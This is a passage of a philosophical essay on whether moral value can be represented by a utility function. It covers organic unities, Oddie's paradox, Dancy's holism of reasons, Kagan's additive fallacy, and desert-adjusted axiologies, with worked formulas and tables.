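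Michael Zimmerman, who casts doubt on Moore's principle in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (2015), has offered another answer. Heathwood reports that, on this view, the bare state of being pleased is too unspecific to have any value. Only a fuller state, such as being pleased about a particular fact, has value, and this value can depend on the fact. Then we don't have to add 3 points for the pleasure alone, and we may be able to keep simple addition.

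Jonathan Dancy also accepts that a part's value can change, though his view is more complicated. According to Fletcher, Dancy allows the value of a part to vary from context to context, and also allows a part to contribute less to a whole than the value it has there. The value of the whole may therefore be less than the sum of the values of its parts, even after those values have changed. *Are there organic unities?* (Dancy 2003) argues for his view from an essential link between values and reasons. *Two kinds of holism about values* (Brown 2007) appeals to such a link to defend Moore's view, and adds that changing values are superfluous, because once we know what a thing is worth considered as a whole, we have no use for a further value that it has as a part of something else.

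Fletcher replies that Moore's view is no simpler. It gives A's pleasure one value instead of three, but it must then evaluate three larger things: the pleasure combined with admiration, with indifference and with loathing. Olson (2004) even counts simplicity in favour of the conditional reading. I find it hard to see how simplicity could settle the matter when we can translate each reading's numbers into the other's.

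### Can changing values restore additive measurement?

If parts change their values, value may seem to be additive after all, since the value of each whole would be the sum of the values its parts have in that whole. Carlson considers a defender of the conditional reading who says that, in Chisholm's case, the music b becomes better than painting a when it accompanies painting c. Then a is no longer better than b in the situation where b∘c is better than a∘c, so monotonicity holds within each situation.

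In the situation where a person contemplates the music and painting c, b∘c is worth 10, and the two paintings a∘c would still be worth 9. If values add up within the situation, b must be worth one more than a, although by itself it is worth one less. We might leave c at 5, raise the music from 4 to 5, and lower a from 5 to 4. But she is not looking at painting a, so it is hard to see why it should lose value. It seems at least as natural to say that the music enhances painting c, or that another similar painting would diminish it. Carlson objects that only the wish to save monotonicity favours the assumption that the music becomes worth more than painting a.

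His objection is stronger in Danielsson's case. When Alf is in prison, monotonicity requires his crime to be less bad than Beth's. It is much more plausible that the crimes remain equally bad, and that Alf's imprisonment is less bad when it follows his own crime. But on that description, adding the same imprisonment to two equally bad crimes still produces wholes of unequal value.

Situations in which nobody goes to prison raise another difficulty. The crimes are equally bad in these situations, so monotonicity implies that punishing the guilty and punishing the innocent would be equally bad too. But our preference for punishing the guilty does not depend on anyone actually going to prison. One could reply that only things that exist in a situation have a value in it. This restriction is drastic, because we often compare things that cannot exist together, such as Cecil being happy at noon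 and Cecil being unhappy at noon. Comparing them requires a scale that covers both situations, and the earlier problems with monotonicity return on such a scale.

Without a common scale, there are too few combinations to measure anything. Suppose b∘c is the only combination that exists in some situation, and the order from best to worst is b∘c, a, b, c. The numbers 5, 4, 3 and 2 represent this order and are additive, since 3 + 2 = 5. But 10, 4, 3 and 2 represent it just as well and are not additive. The ranking gives no reason to prefer the additive numbers. Carlson concludes that it is very doubtful whether the conditional reading has any advantage over Moore's for measurement.

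The failure affects only additive measurement. A function can assign 9 to two similar paintings and 10 to a painting with music without assigning a value to each item in the presence of the others.

### Oddie's paradox

So far the parts have been things that happen, such as crimes and experiences. Philosophers also speak of propositions as having parts, where a part of a proposition is anything it entails. For example, "she is virtuous" is a part of "she is virtuous and happy". Oddie showed that, with parts defined this way, additivity as people usually understand it leads to nihilism, the view that nothing is better than anything else.

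Brown gives a very short version of the argument. Suppose that the value of a conjunction is always the sum of the values of the two propositions conjoined:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y).

If v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y) for all propositions X and Y, then v(X and X) = 2v(X). But "X and X" is the same proposition as X, so v(X) = 2v(X), and therefore v(X) = 0 for every proposition X.

Brown thinks the mistake is to count the same part twice. This is obvious in "X and X", but it also happens with less trivial conjunctions. For example, "she is virtuous" and "she is happy" both entail "she is virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts the value of this common part twice.

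Oddie's solution is to restrict which propositions' values we may add. He starts with factors, which are sets of alternatives exactly one of which must be true, such as virtuous or vicious. To evaluate outcomes, we need at least two factors. They must be independent, meaning that every combination of one alternative from each is possible, and together they must be detailed enough to identify every outcome. Value counts as additive if, for at least one such set of factors, the value of every outcome is the sum of the values of its alternatives.

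In the Kantian example, where the outcomes have the values 3, 1, −1 and −3, virtue and happiness are independent factors. Virtue and what Oddie calls just deserts are also independent. A person gets her just deserts if she is virtuous and happy, or vicious and unhappy. This is the same fit between happiness and virtue that earlier turned the Kantian function into a plain sum, so the Kantian's values are additive on Oddie's definition.

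The only other choice of factors, happiness and fit, does not work, because a happy person makes for a better outcome than an unhappy one when there is fit (3 against −1) but a worse one when there is misfit (−3 against 1).

Schwarz treats his bicycle example similarly. He doesn't like riding while listening to music because he can then focus on neither, so riding and listening are not the only things that ultimately matter to him. In both cases we look for a further feature that explains the interaction, and we count it separately.

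A suitable feature may not exist. Oddie discusses an absolutist who holds that the outcome in which a virtuous person is happy is better than the other three, which are equally good. Take any two independent factors with two alternatives each, and let X and Y be the alternatives that hold in the best outcome. If the absolutist's values were additive, Y would have a higher value than not-Y, since X with Y is better than X with not-Y. But Y and not-Y would also have the same value, since not-X with Y is as good as not-X with not-Y. The absolutist's values are therefore not additive on any choice of factors. A simple utility function still represents them, giving 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the rest.

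Brown thinks Oddie's condition is too restrictive for another reason. If the factors are independent, the number of outcomes is the product of the numbers of alternatives for each factor, so it can never be prime. If there are exactly five outcomes, no set of factors meets the condition, and value fails to be additive whatever the outcomes are worth, which does seem arbitrary.

### Adding up denials

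Brown prefers to allow any division into parts as long as the parts do not overlap. Two propositions overlap if both entail some proposition that is not a tautology, and so they fail to overlap exactly when at least one of them must be true. His corrected rule is

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y).

The second term covers only what Y adds to X. If Y is X, the rule implies only that a tautology has zero value, so the paradox disappears.

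Repeated division eventually leads to the smallest parts, or atoms. These are the denials of the outcomes, no two of which overlap, and we have already seen them give the right sums in the Kantian example. Brown proves that suitable values for them exist whatever the outcomes are worth. If there are n outcomes (n being at least 2) and their values have the total S, his formula simplifies to this:

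value of the denial of an outcome = S/(n − 1) − value of the outcome.

We can verify this for an outcome worth v by adding the values of the other n − 1 denials. Their first terms sum to S. The values subtracted are those of all the other outcomes, which sum to S − v. The total is S − (S − v) = v.

| Outcome | Kantian value | Value of its denial | Absolutist value | Value of its denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
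| Virtuous and happy | 3 | −3 | 1 | −2/3 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Vicious and unhappy | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Vicious and happy | −3 | 3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The Kantian values sum to 0, so each denial gets the negative of its outcome's value. The absolutist's values sum to 1, so S/(n − 1) is 1/3. The first denial gets −2/3, and the other three get 1/3 each. Her best outcome entails the last three denials, so its value is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1. Each of the other outcomes entails the first denial and two of the rest, so its value is −2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 0. The construction therefore works even where no choice of independent factors does.

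The sum also preserves the Kantian interaction. Making an unhappy virtuous person happy replaces the denial worth −3 with the one worth −1, a gain of 2. Making an unhappy vicious person happy replaces the denial worth 3 with the one worth 1, a loss of 2. Happiness can change the sum differently in the two cases because different propositions enter it.

Someone who believes in additivity may find Brown's construction unsatisfying. She thinks a whole has its value because its parts have theirs, and the construction seems to reverse that order of explanation. We choose the values of outcomes first and then work out what the denials would have to be worth.

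Brown grants that the explanatory view is a significant claim, but says he is not discussing it. He also finds it very implausible for propositions, because the atoms are the least specific propositions of all, and we ought to evaluate things using more information rather than less. He adds that it is still worth knowing that the sums can always give the right values, because critics often allege that additivity is inconsistent with views such as Kant's.

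I think the objection is right about explanation. Suppose we add a fifth possible outcome worth 10 to the Kantian four. S is then 10 and n − 1 is 4, so S/(n − 1) rises from 0 to 2.5, and the value of the denial of "virtuous and happy" rises from −3 to −0.5, although the four original outcomes are worth the same as before. A value that changes whenever we consider another possibility can hardly explain why it is good for a virtuous person to be happy. But Brown's reply is correct against a critic who says only that Kant's values cannot be sums, because that claim is false.

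Alm (2004), in *Atomism About Value*, defends an explanatory claim of the kind that Brown sets aside. He holds that simple features whose contribution never varies with context ultimately determine the moral value of any object. Brown's construction does not support this view, since it works for every assignment of values, whatever explains them. Even if atomism is false, the values of outcomes may be the same, and the same utility function would then represent them.

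### Parts that can exist by themselves

Additivity is a more demanding condition when the parts are physical objects. Brown explains the difference by whether the parts are complete, meaning that they can exist on their own. Being red is incomplete, because nothing can be red without being some particular shade of red, and the denials of outcomes are incomplete too. A bicycle pedal is complete because it can exist without a bicycle. Some abstract things also have complete parts, since a band can play the introduction to a song and then stop.

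This is why Brown thinks the values of the denials do not matter in practice, and why we may set them however we like. We do not have this freedom with complete parts. If we cut a painting in half, we can hang either half on a wall and judge how good it is, and its value does not depend on what would make the sums correct.

Suppose the painting is good because of the contrast between its two halves, neither of which has any contrast within it. Each half alone might be worth 2 and the whole painting 10, but additivity would make the whole worth only 4. Valuing each half at 5 would misjudge them as pictures, so additivity fails here. Brown expects such organic unities to be quite common among material objects. Now suppose instead that the left half alone is worth 6 and the whole painting only 4, so the painter has a reason to crop it. Additivity would imply that the right half is worth −2,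 which she can check by hanging that half by itself.

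## If reasons change their force with context, is there still a function to write down?

Dancy thinks a part can change its value from one whole to another, and he holds a similar view about reasons, which he calls the holism of reasons in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. A consideration that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it.

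In one of Dancy's examples, something looks red to a person, which would normally give her a reason to believe that it is red. But she also believes she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, so the same appearance is now a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Dancy argues that the usual reason has disappeared, rather than been outweighed by a stronger one. He thinks reasons for action work the same way. The illegality of an act is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it in protest if the law wrongly interferes in private life.

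Some circumstances affect a reason without being reasons themselves. A promise gives someone a reason to act, but not if she made it under duress. Dancy calls the absence of duress an enabling condition, because the promise would not be a reason without it, but it does not itself count in favour of the act. Circumstances can also disable a reason. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but his torturing prevents his sweat from giving us the reason it ordinarily would.

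Vorobej (2012), in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, describes two further roles that Dancy distinguishes. If a woman is in trouble, that fact is a reason for me to help her. The reason is stronger if I am the only other person around (an intensifier) and weaker if the trouble is all her own fault (an attenuator).

### The additive fallacy

On Dancy's view, if a feature mattered in one case, we can reason that it might well matter in another, but not that it must. Yet moral philosophers often draw the stronger conclusion when they argue from paired cases. Thomson describes this method in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*. We imagine two cases that are as similar as possible, except that the agent kills in one and only lets somebody die in the other, and we ask whether the killing is worse.

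James Rachels published the best-known pair of cases in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to gain an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but as he enters the bathroom the child slips, hits his head and drowns, while Jones stands by and watches. Smith's behaviour seems no worse than Jones's, so Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

Shelly Kagan attacks this inference in *The additive fallacy* (1988). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he thinks it relies on the assumption that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. He traces this to what he calls the Additive Assumption, that the status of an act is the sum of the separate positive and negative effects of its factors. He objects that someone might find another equally well-matched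 pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die. If the inference were valid, the two pairs together would prove a contradiction. He also asks why the effects should be added rather than multiplied or combined in some other way.

For a second pair, we can imagine a factory owner who dumps poisonous waste because safe disposal would cost her all her savings, and a stranger dies. Another owner refuses to spend all her savings on an operation that would save a stranger. Neither wants anybody to die. These numbers would fit both pairs:

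| | Death not wanted | Death wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Letting die | −2 | −10 |
| Killing | −10 | −10 |

If k is 1 for killing and w is 1 when the agent wants the death, and each is 0 otherwise, the value is −2 − 8k − 8w + 8kw. Killing makes things worse by 8 when the agent doesn't want the death and makes no difference when the agent does. So the two pairs need not contradict each other.

Kagan's objection is right, but Rachels needs only weak separability, which is weaker than additivity and guarantees that if killing and letting die tie in one matched pair, they tie in all of them. Multiplication can be compatible with this. If killing multiplied the badness of every death by the same number, a tie between Smith and Jones would mean that the number was 1, so killing would be as bad as letting die in every matched pair. Rachels has to exclude an interaction that makes the difference vanish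 in some contexts but not in others.

A defender of paired cases can respond that one of the conflicting judgements is false. Hill does this in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*. He gives his own pair of cases, in which killing seems worse, and holds that at least one of the two intuitions must be mistaken. Each side therefore needs an error theory, which explains why a false judgement seems true. One might suggest, for example, that Smith and Jones are both so wicked that we overlook the extra wrong in Smith's act. Rachels was also prepared to give up some intuitions, and in *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979) he calls his Equivalence Thesis, that letting die is as bad as killing, a radical idea that would require us to do so.

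This reply removes the contradiction, but it assumes that killing has the same importance in every context, which is what Kagan questions. A holist can accept both intuitions, but she must explain why killing would stop mattering when the agent wants the death. Dancy agrees that there must always be such an explanation. If she has none, an error theory may be the better choice.

### How many numbers a holist needs

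We can write Dancy's other examples as interactions in the same way, with promises, duress and unjust laws as variables in a utility function. Each letter in the table is 1 if the circumstance is present and 0 if it is not. The last column shows how much doing the act adds to the outcome's value, with numbers chosen for illustration.

| Example | Circumstances | Value added by the act |
|---|---|---|
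| Promise and duress | she promised (p), under duress (d) | 5p − 5pd |
| Intensifier | a woman is in trouble (t), nobody else is around (o) | 4t + 3to |
| Attenuator | a woman is in trouble (t), through her own fault (f) | 4t − 2tf |
| Reversal | the act is illegal (l), the law is unjust (u) | −3l + 5lu |

A free promise adds 5 and a promise under duress adds nothing. Breaking a just law takes away 3, but breaking an unjust one adds 2. The letters d, o, f and u appear only in products because these circumstances matter only by changing the force of something else. Vorobej argues similarly, without the algebra, that when Dancy's enablers, intensifiers and attenuators are not reasons in their own right, they all involve one relation, in which a consideration that is irrelevant by itself changes the strength of another.

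People who disagree about which consideration is the reason can still arrive at the same utility function, 5p − 5pd. Dancy would say that the promise is the reason and the absence of duress enables it to be one. Some atomists, who think that a reason has the same force everywhere, would say that the whole reason is that she promised freely. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever discuss such views in *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016), and mention the worry that if reasons are such large complexes of facts, the same reason will seldom recur.

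However complicated the interactions are, there is a formula as long as the considerations are finite in number. Suppose there are ten, each either present or absent. They can occur in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so, as *Separability* points out, one may have to store up to 1,024 numbers. We can turn such a list of values into a sum with interactions:

1. Begin with the value of the case in which none of the ten is present.
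2. For each consideration, add a term for the difference it makes when it is the only one present.
3. For each pair, add a term for whatever the earlier terms leave out when exactly those two are present.
4. Do the same for each group of three, each group of four and so on, up to all ten.

Each new term corrects the total for one combination without changing the totals for combinations already handled, so the final formula gives the correct value for every case. It has one constant, 10 single terms, 45 terms for pairs, 120 for groups of three and so on, for a total of 1,024 terms.

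An additive function of ten considerations needs only 11 numbers, a weight for each consideration and a constant. One weight per consideration is enough because only the difference between its value when present and its value when absent matters.

So a holist's function takes more numbers to specify. If value is additive, the values of eleven well-chosen cases determine the other 1,013. If there are no restrictions, someone who knows the values of 1,023 cases still has to look at the last one, as Dancy recommends. There are many positions in between. For example, a holist who thinks that considerations interact only in pairs needs 56 numbers.

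Holism is therefore compatible with simple principles. Ridge and McKeever suggest that Kant was himself a holist of this kind. On their reading, the fact that an act would promote someone's happiness counts in its favour if the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise does not count at all. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles there are would be cosmic accidents. Whether they would be accidents depends on what goodness is. If being good just is being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that malicious pleasures are never good.

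### Functions that nobody can state

Moral particularists such as Dancy deny that moral thought depends on principles, while generalists hold that it does. Some particularists also believe that no finite set of principles can explain all the moral truths. One reason to think so is that the exceptions to a principle may never run out. For example, a generalist who holds that we have a reason to keep our promises has to exclude promises to do something immoral, then promises made under duress, and Dancy sees no obvious point at which the exceptions must stop.

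Even if they never stop, a function may still exist, since nobody needs to have a rule for working out its values. Particularists and generalists usually agree that there can be no moral difference between two cases without some non-moral difference, a claim known as the supervenience of the moral. It implies that outcomes that are alike in every non-moral respect have the same moral value. (It does not guarantee that the ranking is complete and transitive or that it meets the countability condition.)

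A utility function can exist even if no finite formula expresses it. Suppose we can arrange the outcomes in an endless list, and each is simply good or bad. In any given notation, we can list the finite formulas too, starting with the shortest. Let the first outcome be good if the first formula makes it bad, and bad if not, and so on for each outcome and the formula at the same position. The resulting assignment differs from every formula in at least one case, so no formula in that notation expresses it. Yet it has a utility function, which gives 1 to the good outcomes and 0 to the bad ones. In practice, even a finite formula can be too long to use. Two hundred yes-or-no considerations have more than 10⁶⁰ combinations, far too many to list in a table.

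The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes an argument from supervenience meant to show that true absolute principles exist. If an act is wrong, any act exactly like it is also wrong, so a complete description of the act gives us a generalisation with no exceptions. But Ridge and McKeever report that both sides generally refuse to count such generalisations as principles, because they include irrelevant details and explain nothing. According to *Particularism and Supervenience*, Dancy also argues that supervenience cannot account for how non-moral features make something right or wrong.

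Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave a stronger argument against particularism in 2000. We learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples. If right acts had nothing in common except membership in an endless list, they argue, we could not have learned from the examples how to apply the word to new cases. They conclude that there must be a pattern in the non-moral features of right acts. As Ridge and McKeever note, this argument needs premises about meaning or knowledge in addition to supervenience.

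Dancy's account of moral learning offers a way to resist the conclusion. He compares a moral concept such as cruelty to the word "and". The word is used differently in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", and a competent speaker knows a range of such uses without knowing any core meaning they share. Similarly, experience can teach us the various differences cruelty can make, and prepare us to recognise new ones.

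Generalists can reply that speakers also recognise ungrammatical sentences without being able to state the rules, yet grammar has rules. This seems a good reply to anyone who argues that, because we cannot state a pattern, there is none. Jackson, Pettit and Smith give us reason to think that what we have learned about right and wrong takes some finite form, because we are finite learners. But perhaps nobody can write that form down, and what we have learned may not cover every case.

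The existence of a function is not in dispute here, as a debate described by Ridge and McKeever makes especially clear. Selim Berker attributes to particularists the view that no finite expression captures the function from all the reasons in a situation to the rightness or wrongness of the acts. He objects that without such an expression they cannot explain what it is for a reason to count in favour of something. If he is right, particularists have a problem with their concept of a reason, but the function still exists.

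### What else one could have chosen

Duress, unjust laws and a murderer's wishes are part of the outcome, so a function over outcomes can take them into account. The alternatives an agent rejected are harder to include. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, illustrate the difficulty with an example from Amartya Sen. At a dinner party, it is impolite to take the biggest piece of cake. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, a guest may take the medium or the small one. If only the medium and small pieces are left, she may take only the small one.

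Suppose the permissible choices are always the available ones with the highest number. Then the first situation requires the medium and small pieces to have the same number, and the second requires the small piece to have a higher number than the medium one, so no utility function over pieces of cake can meet both requirements.

Some moral views have the same structure. Dietrich and List discuss satisficing utilitarianism, on which an option is permissible if its total welfare is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. If the options have total welfare 100, 85 and 70, only the first two are permissible. If the best option is unavailable, the other two are both permissible, since 70 is more than 0.8 × 85 = 68. So a ranking that always put the permissible options at the top would have to place 85 above 70 in the first situation and tie them in the second. But total welfare is still a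 utility function for the value of outcomes. The satisficer only denies that we must always choose the best option. Such a case shows that moral value has no utility function only if we also assume that the right choice is always the best one.

Dietrich and List's own method is to rank sets of properties instead of options. A context K is a situation of choice, including the options available in it. A reasons structure specifies which properties are morally relevant in each context, and it includes a weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties. If N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in context K, then

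x is permissible in K if and only if N(x, K) ranks at least as high as N(y, K) for every available option y.

They call a property an option property if whether an option has it depends only on the option, and a relational property if it also depends on the context. Being vegetarian is an option property of a meal, and being the most calorific meal on the menu is a relational one. The relevant property in the cake example is being polite, which is relational because the medium piece has it exactly when there is a bigger one. Ranking options that have this property above those that lack it gives the right answer in both situations.

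A holistic theory can still have a utility function. Dietrich and List call a theory holistic if adding the same properties to two sets can change their order. With the numbers in the earlier table, for example, having no relevant properties (0) ranks above breaking a law (−3), but once we add that the law is unjust, breaking it (2) ranks above obeying it (0). If the options are whole outcomes, the injustice of the law is an option property. If all the relevant properties are option properties, and the same ones are relevant in every context, then each outcome has the same set of relevant properties whatever the alternatives are. If the ranking of these sets is also complete and transitive and meets the countability condition, we can give each set a number and give each outcome the number of its set. This doesn't require the weighing relation to be separable.

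When relational properties matter, we can still try to include them in the outcomes. Taking the biggest piece of cake available and taking the same piece when there was a bigger one are then different outcomes, worth perhaps 0 and 1. This seems legitimate, since an outcome is supposed to include everything that matters morally. The resulting function is informative because it implies that if the host brings out an even bigger cake, the guest may take the piece that was previously too big.

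One could go further and include the whole context in the description of each option. Dietrich and List prove that a ranking can then reproduce any set of verdicts about what is permissible. Each option now occurs in only one context, so we can rank the permissible options in that context equally and above the others. But we learn nothing from this ranking beyond the verdicts, and it has no implications for new situations. Dietrich and List therefore regard it as a cumbersome redescription rather than an explanation.

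Dietrich and List's framework also covers some theories whose weighing relation is not transitive. In one example, option y is impermissible whenever x is available, and everything else is always permissible. If only option properties can be relevant, x must rank above y, while a third option z ties with both. No utility function represents that ranking, but we can restore transitivity by counting the availability of x as a relevant property of y. Dietrich and List are unsure whether many plausible moral theories require an intransitive weighing relation, although some philosophers believe that value itself depends on which outcomes we compare.

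## Can desert and equality be written as a utility function?

A promise made under duress may not be binding, and a vicious person's happiness may have no value. In these cases, the interacting features belong to a single act or a single life. On some views about desert and equality, the value of one person's welfare also depends on how other people fare. Value can therefore be non-additive within a life or across lives, and a view can imply either kind of non-additivity without the other.

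### Adjusting pleasure for desert

Utilitarians usually measure the value of an outcome by total welfare, no matter who gets it. Belardinelli (2020), in *Comparative and non-comparative aspects of desert-adjusted axiologies*, repeats W. D. Ross's objection that a utilitarian who can give either 10 units of value to a virtuous person or 50 to a wicked one has to benefit the wicked one. Fred Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, Hedonism, and Desert* (1997), answers such objections by adjusting the value of each pleasure and pain for how far its recipient deserves it. On his account, virtue, rights, needs, bad luck and a past shortage of pleasure can all make a person more deserving.

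Feldman's examples show the size of the adjustment. If somebody deserves 10 units of pleasure and gets 10, the value is 20. If she deserves 100 and gets 100, it is 200. But if she deserves 100 and gets only 1, it is −49, although that one unit is still a pleasure. Let w be the amount she gets and d the positive amount she deserves. When w lies between 0 and d, this formula gives all three values:

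v = w + d − (50/33)(d − w).

In the last example, v = 1 + 100 − 150 = −49. Feldman thinks pleasure beyond what a person deserves still adds value, but at a diminishing rate. When w is above d, we can therefore use a function such as v = 2d + ln(1 + w − d).

In this function, the effect of desert depends on how much pleasure a life contains. If a person has one unit of pleasure, raising what they deserve from 1 unit to 100 lowers the value of their life from 2 to −49. If they have 100 units of pleasure, the same change raises the value from about 6.6 to 200. Since the effect of desert changes direction, no rescaling can turn the function into a sum of one contribution from pleasure and another from desert.

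Feldman also holds that positive desert enhances the goodness of pleasure. Arrhenius, in *Desert as Fit*, points out that this principle conflicts with Feldman's value of −49, because it implies that one unit of pleasure is worth more when the person deserves more. Persson, in *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values*, distinguishes the idea that value depends on the fit between what people get and what they deserve from the idea that it depends on how much they deserve. A utility function can represent either idea and some combinations of them, but no function can both satisfy Feldman's principle without exception and give his value of −49.

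### Kagan's mountains

Kagan's book *The Geometry of Desert* (2012) contains 203 graphs, by the count in Hurka's 2014 review of the book. On a typical graph, the horizontal axis measures a person's welfare and the vertical axis measures how good it is, from the point of view of desert, that she has it. The line rises to a peak at the level she deserves and falls on either side, like a mountain. More virtuous people have peaks further to the right. If the sides are straight and equally steep, the formula is

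D = h − s|w − d|,

where h is the height of the peak, s is the steepness of the sides, and |w − d| is the distance between what she has and what she deserves.

Feit and Kershnar, in *Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, note that Kagan's vertical axis differs from Feldman's, which measures the whole intrinsic value. To get an overall value from Kagan's graph, we can add the welfare itself. With h = 5 and s = 2, the results are:

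| | w = −10 | w = 0 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves 10: desert value D | −35 | −15 | 5 |
| Deserves 10: w + D | −45 | −15 | 15 |
| Deserves −10: desert value D | 5 | −15 | −35 |
| Deserves −10: w + D | −5 | −15 | −25 |

If a person deserves to be happy, more happiness makes the outcome better, at least up to the level she deserves, but if she deserves to suffer, more happiness makes it worse. This is the same Kantian interaction, extended to degrees of welfare.

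If the steepness s is 1/2, the desert value of the vicious person's life still peaks at a welfare of −10, but each unit of welfare above that lowers it by only half a unit. The total therefore keeps rising as he gets happier. Someone can accept that he deserves to suffer and still think that the outcome is better if he does not.

Adding welfare and desert value separately also answers an objection that Hurka makes to Feldman. If deserved pain is simply good, we should be pleased, with no regret, when a criminal suffers his punishment. If we count the two values separately, we can be satisfied that justice is done and still regret the pain. Arrhenius replies that someone who values only the combination of pain and desert can assign the same totals, so the disagreement need not affect the utility function.

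Kagan also considers mountains with curved or unequal sides. He prefers a view on which it is worse for a very virtuous person to get too little than too much, but worse for a slightly virtuous person to get too much than too little. The mountains then tilt differently at different levels of virtue, like a swinging bell. To represent this view, we let s take one value below the peak and another above it, and let both depend on d. Hurka thinks many people will reject the view's implication that it is worse for a vicious person to suffer too little than too much.

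Smilansky, in another review of *The Geometry of Desert*, worries that the graphs hide moral differences. A person who is sometimes very cruel and sometimes very kind can have the same peak as someone who is never very cruel or very kind. People may also deserve something within a range rather than an exact amount. Finally, Smilansky is not sure that the light sentences courts gave for serious war crimes were better than no punishment, although they brought the guilty closer to what they deserved.

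These are good objections to a single line with one peak, but we can answer them by changing the function. It can take virtue and vice as separate inputs, have a flat top, and dip between no punishment and the deserved punishment. Only vagueness about where the range begins and ends is a deeper problem, because it may leave some outcomes unranked.

### Adding desert across lives

Feldman and Kagan both recognise non-comparative desert, which depends only on how a person fares and what she herself deserves. Feldman values an outcome by adding up the adjusted values of all the lives in it:

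V = v(w₁, d₁) + v(w₂, d₂) + … + v(wₙ, dₙ).

Each person's term may combine their welfare and desert in a complicated way, but it does not depend on anyone else's welfare or desert. The function is therefore additive across people, although it is not additive within a life.

A sum of this kind can favour equality. Arrhenius proposes that the value of a life is its pleasure plus the value of the fit between pleasure and desert, and that improving the fit matters more when the mismatch is greater. For people with positive desert, one function of this sort is

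v = w + d − (w − d)²/d.

Suppose two people each deserve 10 units and we have 10 to share between them. If each gets 5, each life is worth 12.5 and the total is 25. If one gets all 10, the lives are worth 20 and 0, for a total of 20. Arrhenius proves that, on his theory, an equal division of any fixed amount is best whenever everyone deserves the same.

With this particular function, the best division of a fixed amount is proportional to desert, even when people deserve different amounts. Giving a person one more unit adds about 3 − 2w/d in value. At the best division this must be the same for everyone, so w/d must be the same too. If one person deserves 20 and another 10, and we have 15 units, the best division is 10 and 5.

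Arrhenius has another reason to let the value of a shortfall depend on how much the person deserves. Someone who has 1 of the 2 units she deserves seems to have a stronger case for another unit than someone who has 99 of 100. Under the function above, the extra unit adds 1.5 to the value in the first case and 1.01 in the second. Arrhenius rejects a formula of Carlson's because it makes the two gains equal.

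Someone can prefer equal shares and still have values that add up across lives. She may think that people are equally deserving and that large shortfalls from what they deserve are especially bad. Malcai and Segev discuss a view on which desert is the basic value and other values, such as equality, derive from it. On the more common view they describe, equality is a separate concern.

### Comparative desert

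Comparative desert concerns how people fare relative to one another, given what each deserves. Belardinelli imagines that Alice and Bob are equally deserving and both have more than they deserve, but Bob has much more than Alice. Giving Alice more makes things worse if we consider each person alone, but it seems to make things better in one way if we compare her with Bob, because equally deserving people would then fare more equally.

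In a simplified version, Alice and Bob each deserve a welfare of 10 and can have either 10 or 15. We value each life by w + D, with h = 5 and s = 2 as before, so a life is worth 15 at welfare 10 and 10 at welfare 15. We then subtract a penalty equal to the difference between their losses of desert value. A person at welfare 10, where desert value peaks, loses nothing, and a person at welfare 15 loses 10.

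| Alice | Bob | Sum over lives | Comparative penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 15 | 15 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Without the penalty, raising Alice from 10 to 15 always lowers the value by 5. With the penalty, the same change lowers the value by 15 if Bob has 10 and raises it by 5 if Bob has 15. Whether the change is an improvement now depends on how much Bob has, so the ranking is not even weakly separable between persons, and no sum of one contribution from Alice and another from Bob can represent it. The last column is still a utility function for this ranking.

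The penalty follows Kagan's own account of comparative desert. *The Ratio View* (2012), a chapter of Kagan's book, discusses the more popular idea that people's welfare should stand in the same ratio as their virtue. Hurka's review reports several objections to this idea. Suppose A is twice as virtuous as B, and B is in 10 units of pain that nobody can relieve. The ratio view seems to imply that A should suffer 20 units. Or suppose A has no virtue and no happiness, and B has some virtue. The ratios then seem to match whether B has 10 units of happiness or a million.

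In the chapter *Similar Offense* (2012), Kagan instead proposes that comparative desert is fully satisfied when everyone suffers the same offence against non-comparative desert. If A's welfare leaves her 5 units of desert value below her peak, B should also be 5 units below his, and they should both have too much welfare or both have too little. This is why the penalty disappears when Alice and Bob both have 15. If one had too much and the other too little, we would add their losses instead of subtracting one from the other.

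Hurka objects that equal losses can lead to very unequal shares. Suppose B is five times as virtuous as A, and his peak is five times as high as hers. If A can have only half of the happiness she deserves, an equal loss leaves B with 90% of what he deserves, which is nine times as much as A has. Hurka also thinks the ratio view can survive some of Kagan's objections. Its defenders can say that a division in which the more virtuous person suffers twice as much is the worst one, not the best, and that not every case need have an ideal division. On either view, whether one person's gain is an improvement can depend on what somebody else has.

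Feit and Kershnar reject comparative desert. In their example, two saints, Sebastian and Thomas, each deserve 20 units of welfare, but Sebastian has 8 and Thomas has 4. If Sebastian falls to 4, comparative desert improves, but Feit and Kershnar find it hard to believe that anything valuable has been gained. They then imagine that the saints live on separate islands and that Sebastian loses part of his hand to an infection. They think his loss would be no worse if Thomas did not exist.

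This is a good, direct test of whether the importance of one person's loss depends on another person. But the effect may be too small to notice. If the loss counts as 4 when Sebastian is alone and 3.8 when Thomas exists, we may well react the same way to both stories.

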